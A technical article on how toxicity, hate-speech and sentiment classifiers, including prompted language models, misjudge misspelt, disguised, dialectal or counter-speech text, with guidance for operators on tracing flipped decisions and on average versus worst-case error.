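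Emoji also caused more errors than spelling changes. GPT-3.5 caught 63.9% of hateful texts that contained a positive emoji, compared with 98.9% of a smaller set of versions without the emoji. The correct label is hardly in doubt, since adding a cheerful emoji to a statement of disgust doesn't make it friendly. These figures are from 2023, and newer models may do better.

### Disguised and coded wording

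Some people alter their spelling on purpose to get past a filter. Whether this counts as ordinary variation or an attack, an operator will find disguised wording in real comments.

Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, studied wording that people alter so that readers still understand it but moderation software doesn't. They wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and altered each in seven ways at five strengths, which produced 700 texts. They then asked seven language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, whether each text contained misinformation.

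The models handled conventional letter substitutions well, and GPT-4o-mini still flagged more than 80% of the sentences at the strongest setting. Most of the models also handled spellings that sound like the original word fairly well. Unfamiliar substitute words were much harder, and all seven models missed most of the sentences even before the strongest setting. Fillies and colleagues conclude that the kind of disguise matters more than the choice of model.

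It is less clear whether the substitute words preserved the label. When the researchers replaced a single word this way, GPT-4o-mini recovered the original only about 40% of the time. If human readers did no better, the altered sentence would no longer spread the false claim, and a model might be right to stop flagging it. The study used language models in place of human readers, so it can't show how well people would do.

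All the sentences in the study were misinformation, so a model that flagged every text would have scored perfectly. The researchers also say that nobody has yet tested whether the results carry over to hate speech.

A Korean study, *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to abuse filtering and includes harmless texts. The researchers started from 2,294 pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. They disguised both sentences in each pair by combining two to four classes of change, based on sound, appearance, other scripts, syllable order and spacing, or added symbols, so a classifier couldn't succeed by treating every disguised text as toxic. People also disguise harmless text in practice. The researchers drew their rules from disguised text on sites such as Google Maps and Booking.com, where the writers were often just reviewing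 a hotel or restaurant.

The study reports F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of toxic texts that the classifier catches. After fine-tuning on ordinary Korean text, XLM-R, a multilingual model, scored 95.1 on ordinary text but 53.7 on disguised text. When the researchers fine-tuned it on disguised text instead, it scored 89.6 on disguised text and 96.3 on ordinary text. Much of the original failure therefore came from a lack of disguised training examples. But the test disguises followed the same rules as the training disguises, so the model may score lower on disguises that follow different rules.

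Readers could still understand the disguised sentences. Three native speakers restored 500 of them, and their versions averaged 95.6 out of 100 for similarity to the originals. A language model fine-tuned for the same job scored 77.9. The speakers' score is better evidence that the changes preserved the labels than the Algospeak study offers. Still, a single F1 score doesn't show how much of the drop came from missed abuse and how much from wrongly flagged neutral sentences.

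### Harmless text that resembles abuse

HateCheck's harmless texts test for the opposite error. The table shows the percentage of these texts that each system got wrong, usually by labelling them hateful. The Llama 3 figures come from *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* and are again averages over several definitions.

| Harmless texts | BERT (25,000 tweets) | BERT (100,000 tweets) | Perspective | SiftNinja | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 |
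|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing without hate | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| Neutral statement about a group | 79.4 | 41.3 | 15.9 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| Positive statement about a group | 78.3 | 47.1 | 46.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.7 |
| Negated hate | 87.2 | 88.0 | 96.2 | 3.8 | 9.0 | 37.0 |
| Objection that quotes hate | 73.4 | 67.1 | 84.4 | 20.2 | 59.0 | 93.8 |
| Objection that refers to hate | 70.9 | 70.2 | 81.6 | 20.6 | 40.4 | 80.5 |
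| Reclaimed slur | 60.5 | 66.7 | 71.6 | 81.5 | 24.7 | 70.7 |

Swear words alone rarely caused an error. The systems had more trouble with names of groups, slurs and phrases that would be hateful in another sentence.

Many of these errors occur because the model doesn't change its decision when a small edit reverses the correct label. For example, "No Muslim deserves to die" is not hateful, but it would be without the negation. Perspective labelled 96.2% of such negated hate sentences hateful, much as it would have labelled their hateful counterparts.

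GPT-3.5 misclassified 249 of the 1,165 harmless English texts (21.4%) but missed only about 0.3% of the hateful ones. (The published summary labels its figures F1 scores, but the individual test results show that the figure for harmless texts is an accuracy.) Llama 3 was also far better at recognising misspelt hate than objections to hate.

GPT-5-mini, a newer model, also erred more often towards flagging. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) used it to label about 7,800 texts that other language models had written and people had already labelled. It called 748 harmless texts hateful (about 18% of the harmless texts) and 270 hateful texts harmless (about 7% of the hateful ones).

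If these rates held on a hypothetical site where 100 of 10,000 comments are hateful, the model would miss about 7 hateful comments and wrongly flag about 1,800 harmless ones. Real comments are probably easier to classify on average than the test texts, some of which came from small models and were nearly incoherent. Some of the human labels may also be debatable. But even a much lower rate of false flags would affect many people.

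### Names of groups

Dixon and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, used sentence templates to test whether a toxicity classifier reacts to a group's name regardless of the sentence's meaning. Röttger and colleagues point out that this earlier work didn't check the labels of its sentences. Annotators did check the labels in HateCheck, and they almost unanimously agreed that statements such as "We are a group of Muslims" are harmless, so a classifier that flags them is clearly wrong.

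The BERT classifier trained on 25,000 tweets made that error 79.4% of the time. GPT-3.5 made it in only 4.8% of English cases. In Hindi, however, GPT-3.5 labelled just 50.7% of neutral statements about groups correctly and gave no label for 4.3%, so it flagged about 45% of them. An operator can't assume that a problem solved in English is also solved in the site's other languages.

The name of a group can also cause a classifier to miss abuse. HateCheck repeats 421 sentences for each of the seven groups, changing only the name. The same BERT classifier labelled 73.9% of them correctly when they named gay people, but only 34.9% when they named women. The correct label doesn't depend on which of these groups a sentence names, so at least 39% of the decisions must have changed when one name replaced the other. The true rate could be higher, since some decisions may have changed in the opposite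 direction.

Perspective's accuracy ranged only from 79.6% to 80.8% across the seven groups. That suggests more even treatment, but some decisions could still have flipped without changing accuracy much, if about as many became correct as became wrong.

Swapping group names only works for sentences that make sense for every group. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), which tests four current language models with identity swaps, counts 132 HateCheck templates tied to particular groups, including 81 about reclaimed slurs. A slur has its own history and usage, so replacing it with a slur for another group can change both the meaning and the correct label.

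GPT-5-mini's agreement with human labels also varied by the group a text was about. Becker and colleagues report F1 scores of 95.9 for texts about Christians and 76.1 for texts about Black people (converted to a scale of 100). These texts differ in more than the name of the group, so the gap isn't a flip rate, but an operator can use it to decide which groups to check first.

### Objections to abuse

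People who object to abuse often repeat it. Someone might quote a hateful remark and call it disgusting, or tell another user to stop insulting immigrants. Researchers call this counter-speech. One person Röttger and colleagues interviewed complained that filters catch users who quote someone to call that person out.

Wrongly flagging objections to hate speech is the most persistent weakness in the HateCheck results. GPT-3.5 flagged 59.0% of objections that quoted hate and 40.4% of those that only referred to it. These two tests account for 159 of its 249 errors on harmless English texts. Llama 3 did worse than the older BERT classifiers on both tests.

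The problem was worse in some other languages. In Arabic, GPT-3.5 correctly labelled only 1.4% of objections that quoted hate. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), which tests Southeast Asian languages, also finds that models routinely misclassify harmless counter-speech. Fine-tuning raised scores on the two counter-speech tests in Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese, Malay and Singlish, but the scores often stayed below chance.

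HateCheck's annotators agreed that these texts are not hateful, but the correct label in a live system also depends on the site's rules. A children's site might ban slurs even in quotations, and flagging the comment there would be correct. Operators should decide which of these texts their rules allow before counting such flags as errors.

### African American English

Classifiers can falsely flag text because of its dialect, even when it contains no slur or group name. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes a body of research in which hate-speech classifiers associate features of African American English with toxicity. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) traced part of the problem to the training labels. Annotators tended to rate tweets in this dialect as more offensive, and models trained on their ratings learned to do the same.

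Annotators were also less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers drew their attention to its dialect. The tweet was the same, so at least some of the original labels reflected unfamiliarity with the dialect rather than what the writer meant.

This makes the error hard to detect with an ordinary accuracy test. If the test labels come from the same kind of annotator as the training labels, a classifier that wrongly flags the dialect will appear correct. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, lists several attempts to reduce racial bias of this kind, but an operator needs better labels to judge whether they work.

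An operator could avoid part of the problem by asking speakers of African American English to write harmless comments in both the dialect and standard English, then counting how often the decision differs within a pair. The speakers would need to confirm that both versions have the same tone, as annotators from Singapore did for the Singlish sentences in the sentiment tests.

### Reclaimed slurs

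As with "queer", the correct label for a slur can depend on who is speaking. Members of the group it targets may use it to express pride or friendship, and a classifier that sees only the text may not be able to tell whether the speaker belongs to that group.

Chance and Chang tested nine systems on 300 social media posts containing the n-word, a slur against gay men or a slur against women. Four were general language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildLlama), four were built for moderation, and the ninth was Perspective, which is now being retired. At least five members of the relevant community labelled each post, and a majority vote decided whether it counted as reclaimed or derogatory. About 59% were reclaimed.

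No system agreed reliably with the community labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all three slurs. It was highest for the slur against women and lowest for the n-word, where almost every system did worse than chance. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right on about 59% of the posts. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model, with definitions added to their prompts, were right more often.

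The comparison was not entirely fair to the models, because the annotators had been told to suppose that the writer belonged to the group and the basic prompt left this out. A second prompt included it, along with definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. This improved the F1 scores of GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and two of the moderation systems, but made Llama 3.1 and WildLlama worse. Missing information therefore explains some of the disagreement, but probably not all.

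The moderation systems were also built for different tasks from the one tested. WildGuard is designed to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. It flagged every reclaimed post, and the researchers counted each flag as an answer of "derogatory". This result is weak evidence of how well WildGuard does its intended job, but a site that used it to screen posts would suppress all of these posts.

Even members of the same community didn't always agree about a post. Chance and Chang note that a majority vote hides this disagreement, and that members of a group can also use a slur to insult each other. Many of the posts have no single correct label that a classifier could learn from the text alone. For these, the researchers suggest human review instead of an automatic decision. In contrast, HateCheck's reclaimed slurs appear in short sentences that its annotators found clear, so it is easier to tell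 when a classifier has mislabeled one.

### A different source of comments

A classifier's errors also depend on where its training data came from. HateCheck fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT model on two different collections of tweets. One of the resulting classifiers correctly labelled 17 of 19 reclaimed uses of the n-word as harmless, and the other got none of them right. That sample is small, but the classifiers also differed widely on neutral statements about groups, as the table above shows.

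These differences didn't show up in tests on familiar data. Each classifier had an F1 score of about 70, averaged over the two labels, on held-out tweets from its own training collection, so an operator who compared only those scores would have had little reason to prefer one classifier over the other.

XLM-T's scores fell when the source of the text changed. Its average F1 was 84.7 on held-out Spanish tweets but 69.5 on the Spanish version of HateCheck, and it fell from 76.3 to 69.6 in Italian. HateCheck is difficult by design, so scores might fall less on text from another ordinary site. Language was not the only factor. XLM-T scored 71.5 in Mandarin, slightly above its 69.5 in Spanish, although it was fine-tuned on no labelled Mandarin examples.

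Many toxicity classifiers learn from comments on Wikipedia talk pages or from Civil Comments, a dataset of reader comments from news sites. One model in the Korean study, trained on the Wikipedia comments, scored 33.3 on ordinary Korean text before any training on Korean. A classifier that gave every text the same label would score about the same, if the score averages over both labels. After training on ordinary Korean text, the model scored 91.9. But the language changed along with the source, so we can't infer from these scores how much accuracy a classifier would lose in a move from Wikipedia to an English news site. The BOSS benchmark isolates the effect of the source better because it trains a toxicity model on Civil Comments and tests it on other English datasets.

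How often a classifier disagrees with human labels can depend on who or what wrote the text, even when the subject and the labelling rules stay the same. GPT-5-mini disagreed with the human labels on 7.0% of the texts written by Vicuna, an older chat model, and on 28.9% of those written by OPT, an older model whose output was often less coherent. An average over all the texts would hide this difference.

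Datasets also differ in what their labels mean. The smaller tweet collection has separate labels for hateful and offensive posts, and Röttger and colleagues counted the posts that were only offensive as non-hateful. Perspective's "toxicity" score covers profanity and other abuse as well as hate. A classifier trained under one of these rules will make apparent errors on data labelled under another, even if it applies its own rule correctly to every comment. This is concept shift, and making the classifier robust to spelling or dialect would not fix it. An operator should relabel a sample of the new comments under the site's own rules before attributing a drop in accuracy to the comments themselves.

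## Tracing a changed decision to its cause

Suppose a sentiment classifier labels this headphone review negative: "Arrived quickly and looks nice, but the sound is terrible." When the reviewer misspells the last word as "terribel," the classifier labels the review positive, though any reader would still see a complaint. If each version gets the same label as before when run again, random variation probably didn't cause the change, and the operator can start looking for what did.

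Three checks help trace a changed decision to its cause: whether the tokens changed, whether the classifier relied on a shortcut, and whether the margin was small. More than one can apply. The first two can explain why the score moved, and the third can explain why the movement was enough to change the label.

### How a typo changes the tokens

A tokenizer gets its vocabulary from a large body of text. One common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new entry. For example, "t" and "h" might become "th", and later "th" and "e" might become "the". The merging stops when the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rarer words stay in pieces. A misspelling such as "teh" can also get its own token. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TokSuite* that this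 is more likely if the tokenizer was trained on web pages, where the typo is common, than on carefully edited text.

BERT's tokenizer, WordPiece, splits a word from left to right, repeatedly taking the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of what remains. The multilingual version of BERT splits the old spelling "capitall" into "capital" and "##l", where "##" marks a piece that continues a word. Most of the other tokenizers in *TokSuite* produce "capit" and "all". Only the first split keeps the familiar word as a token, so the same spelling change can alter the input more for one model than for another.

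Suppose the headphone classifier has a single token for "terrible" but cuts "terribel" into "terri" and "##bel". The model looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token. Training on thousands of complaints has adjusted the vector for "terrible". The vectors for "terri" and "##bel" were learned mostly from other words, perhaps "territory" and "label". Later layers of the model can still combine the pieces into something close to "terrible", but may not do so fully.

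In the first check, the operator prints the tokens for both versions of the text. Occasionally they are identical. For example, multilingual BERT's tokenizer reduces repeated spaces to one, so a doubled space never reaches the model. If the tokens are the same, the edit can't have caused the flip, and the operator should look for variation between runs instead.

A difference in tokens doesn't explain much by itself, because almost every edit changes the tokens. Even capitalizing a letter can change them, since Gemma 2's tokenizer, for example, has separate tokens for "hello" and "Hello", and for each with a leading space.

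### What different tokenizers do to accuracy

Existing language models differ in size and training data as well as in tokenizer, so it is hard to tell how much the tokenizer matters by comparing them. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained 14 models of about a billion parameters each, with the same design, starting values and sources of training text, but different tokenizers. They tested the models on about 5,000 short multiple-choice items, such as completing "The capital of France is". Native speakers had edited the items to reflect how people might write them.

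The researchers report the relative drop, which is the accuracy lost divided by the accuracy on the unedited items. English spelling errors caused an average relative drop of 14%. The drop was 6% for the model with ByT5's tokenizer, which works on bytes (the units computers use to store characters) and so has no word tokens to break up. It was 24% for the model with Tekken, a tokenizer from the company Mistral.

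Broken tokens can't be the only cause, however. On a broader group of English errors that included typos, scanning errors and bad spacing, the byte-based model lost 14%, barely less than the average of 15%. Changing "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week also made 6 of the 14 models answer wrongly. Both words have their own tokens, so the models received a different word rather than a broken one, as they would with "grate" for "great".

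The sizes of these drops don't carry over directly to a sentiment classifier, because the models are small and answer factual questions instead of assigning labels. The researchers also picked questions that most of the models already answered correctly, so edits could lower accuracy far more than they could raise it.

Familiarity with the misspelt form may matter as much as the number of pieces it is split into. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) trained small BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia. For one model, they kept the first and last letters of every word and put the letters between in alphabetical order, which turns "terrible" into "tbeilrre". If each spelling is a single token, the model's input doesn't show that the two share their letters.

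After 500,000 pretraining steps and further training on SST-2, the public set of film-review sentences, the scrambled-text model scored 0.785 on sentiment, compared with 0.847 for a model trained equally long on normal text. The scrambled-text model reached 0.846 after 1.5 million steps. It evidently learned to use the odd spellings after enough exposure to them, though it needed three times as much pretraining to reach that score. Real typos are also less regular. Sperduti and Moreo always scrambled a given word the same way, whereas customers misspell "terrible" in dozens of ways, most of them rare.

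### A new split or new letters?

A typo changes both the visible text and the way the tokenizer splits it, but one can also change the split alone. In many vocabularies, "probable" is normally one token, but it can be replaced with "prob" followed by "able" without changing the text. Jain, Day and Can (2026) call such a replacement "retokenization" in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*.

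They first examined OLMo 2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, at several stages of its training. They gave it programming problems with the normal split and with alternative splits, and measured how much the alternative splits changed the model's internal numbers. In the early and middle layers, this change shrank as training went on. The model was learning to treat different splits of the same text alike, even though its training text had always been split the normal way. But in the final layer, the average change grew. Typos produced a similar pattern.

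Jain and colleagues then compared the two kinds of change by running the model on several alternative splits of each programming problem and, separately, on several misspelt versions. They counted how often at least one attempt solved the problem. The misspelt versions did better at every number of attempts, and the model failed almost every time on fewer problems. The researchers argue that the two sets of results would be much closer if typos worked only by changing the split, and they conclude that a substantial part of the typo effect comes from the changed text itself.

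That conclusion is plausible but hard to express as a proportion. The alternative splits lengthened the prompts more than the typos did, which suggests that they disturbed the input more. Counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds also rewards variety as well as accuracy. And writing a program is very different from choosing between "positive" and "negative". The comparison does show that splitting the same text differently can change a model's output.

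An operator who can feed tokens directly to a classifier can use the method on a single review by keeping the correct spelling of "terrible" but supplying it as "terri" and "##ble". If the label becomes positive, the new split is enough to cause the flip. If it stays negative, the wrong letters probably matter too. The comparison is imperfect because "##ble" and "##bel" are different tokens with different vectors. This check isn't possible on a hosted service that accepts only text, and the result may differ for a model deliberately trained on varied splits.

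### What the typo does to the score

The simplest classifier gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. Negative weights count towards a negative label. The total s then becomes a probability of positive:

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

This is the softmax formula for two labels, with s as the gap between their scores. Suppose "terrible" has a weight of −2.4 and the other words in the headphone review total +0.8. The sum is −1.6, which gives a 17% chance of positive, so the label is negative. The misspelling "terribel" appeared rarely or never in the training data, so its weight is only −0.1. Replacing "terrible" with "terribel" raises the sum to +0.7 and the chance of positive to 67%, which flips the label.

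In this example the typo removed most of the evidence for a negative label, without making any word look positive. The mild praise in the rest of the review was then enough to produce a positive label. The same thing can happen with a modern classifier, even though it doesn't have one fixed weight per word and the effect of "terrible" depends on the words around it.

### How training gives weight to shortcuts

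The weights come from training, and training doesn't distinguish between words that express an opinion and words that merely turn up alongside one. For the simple classifier, each training step changes the weight of word j by

Δw_j = η Σ_i (y_i − p_i) x_ij

Here y_i is 1 if review i is positive and 0 if it is negative, p_i is the classifier's current probability of positive, x_ij is 1 if the review contains the word and 0 otherwise, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The word's weight goes down if reviews containing it are negative more often than the classifier currently predicts.

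Suppose 100 reviews in a training set mention "battery", and 80 of them are negative because people mostly bring up batteries to complain. Another 30 reviews contain "terrible", all of them negative. Training starts with every weight at zero, so the classifier gives each review a 50% chance of being positive. For "battery" the sum is 20 × 0.5 − 80 × 0.5 = −30. For "terrible" it is −15. The first step therefore lowers the weight of "battery" twice as much as the weight of "terrible", just because "battery" is more common.

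Later steps correct some of this. Once "terrible" has a strongly negative weight, the classifier predicts those 30 reviews well and they stop lowering the weights of other words. But a complaint like "The battery lasts an hour" contains no obvious opinion word. Such reviews keep lowering the weight of "battery" until the classifier predicts about the right number of positives among all reviews that mention batteries. The word ends up with a negative weight, which makes it a shortcut. The classifier may then label "It has a battery" negative. Misspelling the word as "batery" in a complaint may also flip a correct negative label, even though the word expresses no opinion.

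Older hate-speech classifiers flagged harmless comments because they contained the names of certain groups, and those names probably gained their influence in a similar way. A fine-tuned classifier has a far more complicated set of numbers to adjust, but its training also rewards anything that helps predict the labels. A prompted model hasn't been trained on the operator's labels, so it can't have learned shortcuts from them, but it may have picked up associations from its general training.

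### Removing one word at a time

The operator can look for a shortcut by deleting one word at a time, rerunning the classifier and recording how far the probability moves. The table shows the results for both versions of the headphone review. The weights are again invented: −2.4 for "terrible", −0.1 for "terribel", +0.9 for "nice", +0.5 for "quickly", −0.4 for "but", −0.3 for "sound", and +0.1 for the remaining words together.

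| Word deleted | Chance of positive, correct spelling | Chance of positive, misspelt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 67% |
| "terrible" or "terribel" | 69% | 69% |
| "nice" | 8% | 45% |
| "quickly" | 11% | 55% |
| "but" | 23% | 75% |
| "sound" | 21% | 73% |

Deleting "terrible" from the correctly spelt review has by far the largest effect, as it should. Deleting "terribel" hardly matters in the misspelt version, which confirms that the classifier no longer recognizes the word. The decision now depends on "nice". The effect of "sound" looks like a small shortcut, since a product's sound can be good or bad.

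Deleting a word leaves a broken sentence, such as "but the is terrible", and the classifier may react to the bad grammar. Replacing the word avoids this. An operator could swap "sound" for "colour", "fit" and "cable" in turn and average the results, since any one replacement may itself affect the result. Recording probabilities is better than recording labels. In the table, only deleting "terrible" changes the label of the correctly spelt review, but every deletion moves the probability.

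A word can have a large effect without being a shortcut; for example, the classifier ought to rely on "terrible". To identify a shortcut, someone has to judge whether the word should determine the label, and then count how often it occurs with each label in the training data, if that data is available. Even then, a word can affect the decision on one review and not on the next.

A small effect doesn't prove that a word is unimportant, either. Suppose the review ended "the sound is terrible and the microphone is useless", and "useless" had a weight of −2.0. Deleting "terrible" would leave a 23% chance of positive, so the label would stay negative, as it would if we deleted only "useless". If we recorded only the labels, we might conclude that neither word mattered, even though either one was enough to keep the label negative. Deleting pairs of words would reveal this, but the number of runs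 grows quickly, and a 50-word review has 1,225 pairs.

### Why the same typo doesn't always flip the label

The typo doesn't change the longer review's label because that review's score starts with a larger margin below the threshold. With both negative words spelt correctly, the score is −3.6 and the chance of positive is about 3%. With "terribel", the score is −1.3 and the chance is 21%. The typo raises the score by 2.3 in both reviews, but the shorter one starts only 1.6 below the threshold, so its label flips to positive.

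The shorter review had an 83% chance of being negative and a 17% chance of being positive, a margin of 0.66. Despite this large margin, the label flipped because nearly all the negative evidence was in one word. If the other words had totalled +2.2 instead of +0.8, the margin would have been only 0.10, and misspelling a minor word like "sound" could have flipped the label. The two cases call for different responses. In the first, the operator would want the classifier to cope better with misspelt opinion words. In the second, the review was close to undecided before the typo, so it may be better to send it to a person.

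### Spelling and margins in French

In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured these effects on real models by making three kinds of change to French text. They left out apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai"), removed accents ("ecole" for "école"), or replaced a letter with its neighbour on a French keyboard. They built 4,200 sets, each with an original text, a lightly edited version and a heavily edited version. Light editing changed about 5% of words and heavy editing about 10%, or half those rates for apostrophes. The heavily edited version kept all the light edits and added more, so each set shows what happens as errors build up in the same text.

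The texts covered seven tasks with fixed answers, including rating Amazon reviews on a five-point scale, reading comprehension and mathematics. The researchers excluded typos that produced another common French word, so the results provide little evidence about slips like "grate" for "great". Two language models checked all the texts for changes in meaning, and three people with good French checked a random sample of 210 sets. The three almost always agreed with one another.

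The researchers prompted all six models, three from the Qwen3 family and three from Gemma 3. They used 840 of the sets to adjust probabilities and tested the models on the other 3,360. The table compares the originals with the heavily edited versions.

| Model | Accuracy, original (%) | Accuracy, heavily edited (%) | Accuracy after spelling repair (%) | Answers changed by heavy edits (%) | Right-to-wrong flips in lowest-margin quarter (%) |
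|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.96 | 72.17 | 73.10 | 5.89 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.39 | 77.08 | 77.86 | 4.91 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.65 | 79.97 | 80.30 | 4.49 | 93.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.41 | 61.07 | 61.70 | 11.52 | 63.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75.86 | 74.70 | 74.91 | 6.67 | 85.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.66 | 78.04 | 78.27 | 5.36 | 86.7 |

Heavy edits lowered accuracy slightly, by 0.63 to 1.79 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the losses for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B were clearly distinguishable from chance. In each family, the larger models lost less accuracy.

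For Qwen3-8B, about 198 answers changed, though the number of correct answers fell by only 60. Of the changed answers, 115 went from right to wrong, 55 from wrong to right, and about 28 from one wrong answer to another.

Keyboard typos lowered scores the most, by 0.89 to 4.02 points. On the Amazon reviews alone, heavy keyboard typos lowered the six models' scores by 2.5 to 6.25 points. Each of those figures is based on only 160 reviews, and ratings on a five-point scale are easier to disturb than a choice between positive and negative, but all six models got worse.

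The researchers sorted each model's originally correct answers into four equal groups by margin. If margin made no difference, each group would contain about a quarter of the right-to-wrong flips. For five of the six models, the group with the smallest margins contained more than 80% of the flips. For Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model, it contained 63.5%.

Of the about 620 answers in Qwen3-8B's lowest-margin group, 99 (16%) flipped to a wrong answer, compared with fewer than 1% in the other three groups combined. Margin is therefore a good guide to which decisions are at risk, though any particular edit leaves most of those decisions unchanged. Some of the pattern may come from the mix of tasks, because the lowest-margin group probably contains more questions from harder tasks.

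### How much of a misspelt word survives

Yu and colleagues also deleted the misspelt words from each edited text and measured how strongly the model preferred the correct answer over the highest-scoring wrong one. On average, deleting the words weakened that preference much more than misspelling them did. For heavy edits, misspelling weakened it only 20% to 27% as much as deletion. The models apparently still used most of the information in a misspelt word, which fits the low flip rates for spelling edits in the English sentiment tests.

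In the cases that had flipped from right to wrong, however, two of the Gemma models preferred the correct answer more strongly with the misspelt words deleted than with them left in. Some improvement would be expected from selection alone, because the researchers had picked these cases because the misspelt version failed, and they hadn't applied the same filter to the deleted version. The improvement therefore doesn't by itself show that the misspelt words misled the models.

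Repairing the spelling is another way to test whether spelling was the cause. The researchers ran the texts through LanguageTool, a spelling and grammar checker, and accepted only corrections that restored an apostrophe or accent, or replaced a letter with one from a neighbouring key. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on heavily edited text rose from 72.17% to 73.10%, compared with 73.96% on the originals. Restoring word forms recovered about half of the measured loss.

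The other half of the loss also comes from the misspellings, since the original and edited texts differ only in spelling. A perfect repair would have recovered all of it, so the checker must have missed some errors or corrected them wrongly. Its corrections to the edited texts fixed 83 of Qwen3-8B's answers and spoiled 52 others. On the unedited texts it did little harm, fixing 5 answers and spoiling 4. An operator who repairs a single flipped review should therefore read the corrected text before drawing conclusions, because a label that doesn't flip back may only mean that the checker didn't restore the word.

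### Confidence after an edit

The third check uses the model's probabilities, and edits can change how reliable those are. Among Qwen3-14B's answers with a confidence between 40% and 50%, the average confidence was close to 46% for both original and heavily edited texts, but 50.91% of the answers were correct on the originals and only 33.58% on the edited texts. (An answer can win with less than 50% when there are more than two options.) The two groups contain different questions, so this doesn't show that any one answer became less reliable. But an operator who had learned from clean text how often answers with 46% confidence were correct would have trusted the model too much on text full of typos.

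Expected calibration error, the usual measure of how well confidence matches accuracy, would not have shown this. It groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For Qwen3-14B, it improved slightly, from 6.49% on the originals to 6.02% on the heavily edited texts. Other measures did get worse, including negative log-likelihood, which is higher when a model gives the correct answer a lower probability. It rose more for Qwen3-32B than for Qwen3-14B, even though the larger model lost less accuracy.

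The researchers corrected the probabilities by dividing each model's scores by a fixed number, a temperature, before applying softmax. They chose the temperature using only the original texts, then applied it to the edited ones. This cut calibration error on heavily edited text from 5.61% to 2.43% for Qwen3-8B and from 24.19% to 5.55% for Gemma-3-4B. The method takes little work to set up because it needs no examples of misspelt text. For every model, combining it with spelling repair gave better probabilities than either method alone on two of the three measures.

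Dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so this calibration can't reverse a flip when the model picks the most likely label. In a system that sends uncertain texts to a person, it can change how many texts fall below the cut-off. A single number per model also may not fix a gap that appears in only one range of confidence, like Qwen3-14B's. An operator with a cut-off at 50%, for example, would need to check accuracy just above and just below it, on both clean and misspelt reviews.

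## Telling ordinary variation from an adversarial attack

A customer who types "terribel" doesn't know that the misspelling will make the classifier label the complaint positive. An attacker would try one misspelling after another until the label changed. Both can produce exactly the same text, so nobody can tell a typo from an attack by looking at a single review. The two differ in how the writer arrived at the misspelling, and that determines which error rate an operator should measure.

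### Average error and worst-case error

For ordinary variation, the relevant figure is the average error on texts drawn from a new distribution Q, such as reviews that customers type on their phones:

average error = E_(x,y)~Q [ 1(f(x) ≠ y) ]

Here f(x) is the classifier's label for text x, y is the correct label, and 1(...) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. E is the average over texts.

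For an attack, the texts come from the original distribution P, and each one has a set S(x) of permitted versions, including the unedited text:

worst-case error = E_(x,y)~P [ max over x′ in S(x) of 1(f(x′) ≠ y) ]

Worst-case error counts a text as wrong if the classifier mislabels even one permitted version of it. Suppose the classifier mislabels one of a review's 50 permitted versions. If customers are equally likely to write any of the 50, that review adds 1/50 to the average error but 1 to the worst-case error.

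| | Ordinary variation | Adversarial attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the change | A writer with no interest in the classifier | Someone who wants a wrong decision |
| Knowledge of the model | None | Anything from the final label to every parameter |
| Tries per text | One | As many as the system allows |
| Meaning | Can change, and the correct label then changes with it | Has to survive, or the attacker gains nothing |

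*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) sorts attacks by what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, a grey-box attacker sees its probabilities, and a black-box attacker sees only its decisions. Someone who posts comments and watches which ones disappear has black-box access. If the site also displays a toxicity score, that person can see which edits move a comment closer to the threshold. Attackers can also test edits on their own model, because edits that fool one model sometimes fool another.

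### Fifty edits and one search

Suppose that each of 50 permitted edits flips a correct decision with probability 2%, independently of the others. A customer who happens to make one of these edits causes a flip 2% of the time. An attacker who tries all 50 fails only if none of them works, so the chance of success is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

An attacker with only five tries would succeed on about 10% of texts. The classifier is equally fragile in all three cases.

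Flips cluster in some texts because the effects of real edits are not independent. A review classified by a small margin may flip under many edits, while a clear-cut one may flip under none. Different misspellings of "terrible" also tend to remove the same evidence. A text with ten working edits counts only once in the worst-case error, so when flips cluster, a search for a working edit succeeds on fewer texts. The table shows how large this effect is when the average over all edits stays at 2%.

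| How the flips fall | One random edit | Search over all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one working edit for every text | 2% | 100% |
| Independently | 2% | 64% |
| 80% of flips in one quarter of the texts | 2% | 42% |
| All flips in one tenth of the texts | 2% | 10% |
| Every edit works on 2% of texts, none on the rest | 2% | 2% |

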